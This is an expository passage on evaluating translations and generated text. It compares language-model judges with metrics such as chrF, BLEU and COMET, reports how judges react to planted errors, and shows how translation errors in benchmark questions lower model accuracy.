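A language model can also judge the outputs directly. Lavie and colleagues compared such judges with ordinary metrics in 14 language pairs. The middle column of the table shows how well each judge or metric agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better. The last column shows how well it agreed with them about different translations of the same passage. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

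| Rater | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| chrF | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| COMET-22 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The language models were the best at comparing whole systems but did worse than chrF on single passages. This suggests that a robustness test can use a language model judge to estimate the average loss over many sentences, but should treat its score for any one changed output with more caution. The models are from 2025, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

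COMET-22's result is surprising because Kocmi and colleagues had found COMET-style metrics much more reliable than BLEU for comparing unrelated systems. Part of the explanation is that some translation systems in the 2025 competition had been tuned to score well on such metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.77, level with BLEU. The passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and Lavie and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand the outcome.

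Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, tested ten language models, all now old, as judges of text in seven languages. They had GPT-4o alter titles and summaries in specified ways and checked the results by hand. The ten models then scored the original and altered texts from 1 to 5. The table shows the average number of points that a title lost when altered.

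| Change to the title | Gemini 1.5 Pro, English | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Telugu | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 3.05 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones of the same type | 2.10 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| Uncommon word or phrase | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| More complicated sentence | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

Gemini separated the changes well. In English, it deducted nine times as many points for a false negation as for an uncommon word. GPT-3.5 separated them poorly in Urdu, where it deducted more than two-thirds as many points for a complicated sentence as for a negation. Chang and colleagues wanted titles to be simple, so a small penalty for an uncommon word was correct in their test, but it would be a false alarm in a test of meaning. The averages don't show how many false negations a judge missed, because an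 average loss of 1.5 points could come from moderate penalties for all of them or heavy penalties for only some.

Giving the judge a reference often made its scores agree less with human scores. For GLM-4-Flash in English, the correlation fell from 0.63 to about 0.25. Newer models may use references better. In Lavie and colleagues' comparison, TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, agreed with people about single passages more often with a reference (0.55) than without one (0.50).

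Judges can also favour some kinds of writing over others. In the sign-language study, four language models scored the translations from 0 to 100, and their average scores were 1 to 5 points higher after GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the text. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that language models give higher scores to text written by language models, although the paraphrases may simply have been more fluent. Better style can hide an error. One system translated a forecast of night frost as "severe frost", although the reference didn't describe the frost as severe. The paraphrase kept the exaggeration as "very frosty", and the score rose from 75 to 85.

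Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, found more serious misses in longer Chinese texts. They damaged 50 pieces written by language models by dropping up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeating up to three paragraphs, or changing the genre from the one requested. GPT-4o then judged the results using two methods. In one, it chose its own criteria and gave an overall score in a single answer. In the other, Tree-of-Writing, it scored content, format and overall impression separately, and a fixed formula combined the scores. Both methods use a scale of about ten points.

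| Damage | Single answer | Tree-of-Writing | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages dropped | −0.06 | −0.36 | −7.27 |
| Paragraphs repeated | −0.30 | −0.49 | +4.23 |
| Turned into an official document | +0.20 | −0.97 | −1.56 |
| Turned into a poem | +0.82 | −0.62 | −8.50 |

When the judge gave a single answer, its scores barely changed if passages were missing and rose if pieces had been turned into poems. BLEU scores rose when paragraphs were repeated. Tree-of-Writing lowered the score every time, probably because the judge has to rate format separately, so elegant language can't make up for the wrong genre. The sample was small, at fifty texts, and GPT-4o is an old judge, but the result agrees with the reasoning behind MQM, which also requires specific faults to be identified before a score is computed.

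In the meeting example, a current model would almost certainly detect the swapped days if asked whether both sentences give the same new date. It is more likely to miss such an error when the text is long and otherwise well written and the prompt asks only how good the text is. Before relying on a model as a judge, a researcher can measure how often it rejects rewordings that people have approved and how often it misses errors that people have planted. The test needs to use the same language, text length and prompt as the real evaluation, since all three affect the results.

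### What errors cost in use

A researcher can measure the effects of using a text rather than judge the text itself. Thellmann and colleagues did this with tests for language models. Developers often machine-translate English test questions to find out how well a model works in other languages, and a translation error can change a question's correct answer.

| Original | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
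| "shorter distance" | Danish for "shorter time" | A question about stopping distance becomes one about stopping time |
| "feet" | Slovenian for "metres" | The calculation no longer works |
| "Wrong" | French "Faux" ("false") | A moral judgement becomes a factual one |

In each of these examples, a model answered the English question correctly and the translated one incorrectly. All three errors involve only a word or two, so they would barely change the score on a surface metric.

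To estimate the average effect, the researchers tested eight language models on questions about school science, mathematics and many academic subjects. They fitted the following model to 4,993 answers:

P(correct) = σ(b₁T + b₂S + b₃E + C).

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the English question already had a flaw, and E is 1 if the language model answered the English version correctly. C accounts for differences between languages, tests and models, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers calculated how much this probability changes on average when T goes from 0 to 1.

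Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which of four language models marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. When xCOMET-XXL marked the errors, the corresponding drops were 4.6 and 6.2 points, though the 4.6-point drop was only borderline significant. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the translated items, so the overall loss was about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points.

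This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer in another language for reasons the formula doesn't include. Flaws in the English originals are unlikely to explain the correlation, because the result barely changed when the researchers ignored those flaws.

An average fall of about 7 points also suggests that most of the marked errors did not affect the answer. T is 1 both for a clumsy phrase and for "metres" in place of "feet", so the average probably combines many harmless errors with a few that ruined the question. The errors hardly affected the ranking of the models, because all the models lost a similar amount. A developer could therefore use these translations to find out which model is best, but not to measure how well a model does mathematics in Slovenian.

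Testing a text by its use rarely flags harmless rewording as an error, since a reworded question normally has the same answer. In the meeting example, people who received the reworded announcement would come on Friday, while those who received the reversed one would come on Tuesday. The test misses errors that don't affect the chosen task. For example, it would miss rudeness in a translation of the announcement, because everyone would still come on the right day.

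### Changes that only a purpose can settle

Some changes are harmful in one setting and harmless in another, so better detection alone can't classify them. These examples are invented:

| Clean output | Perturbed output | Harmless in | Harmful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take ibuprofen with food." | "Take a painkiller with food." | A character's line in a novel | A patient's leaflet |
| "I'm afraid we can't offer a refund." | "No refund." | A database of complaints | A letter to the customer |
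| "The crisis … the crisis" | "The crisis … the turmoil" | A newspaper column | A contract that defines "crisis" |

In the first row, the perturbed output is vaguer but not false. Chang and colleagues made this kind of change in summaries by replacing words with more general ones, and counted it as a loss of information. In English, it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score by 0.03 points and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Whether the scores should have fallen further depends on whether the exact word mattered. A test for entailment in both directions would flag the change equally in the leaflet and the novel, since ibuprofen is a painkiller but not every painkiller is ibuprofen.

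The refund example loses its tone but keeps the decision. Both versions would give the same answers to questions about the facts. Whether the lost tone counts as a flaw depends on the style the user asked for, as with slang and stretched words.

Whether a change of alphabet is harmful can depend on who uses the translation. Lavie and colleagues report that some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic, and they treat this as a critical failure. Serbian readers use both alphabets, so the translation might serve a private reader well, but a public office that publishes in Cyrillic couldn't use it.

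MQM can handle such cases if its guidelines describe the reader and how the text will be used. An annotator could then mark "a painkiller" as a major error in the leaflet and leave it unmarked in the novel. Without that description, two annotators could justifiably give the same sentence different scores, one −5 and the other 0.
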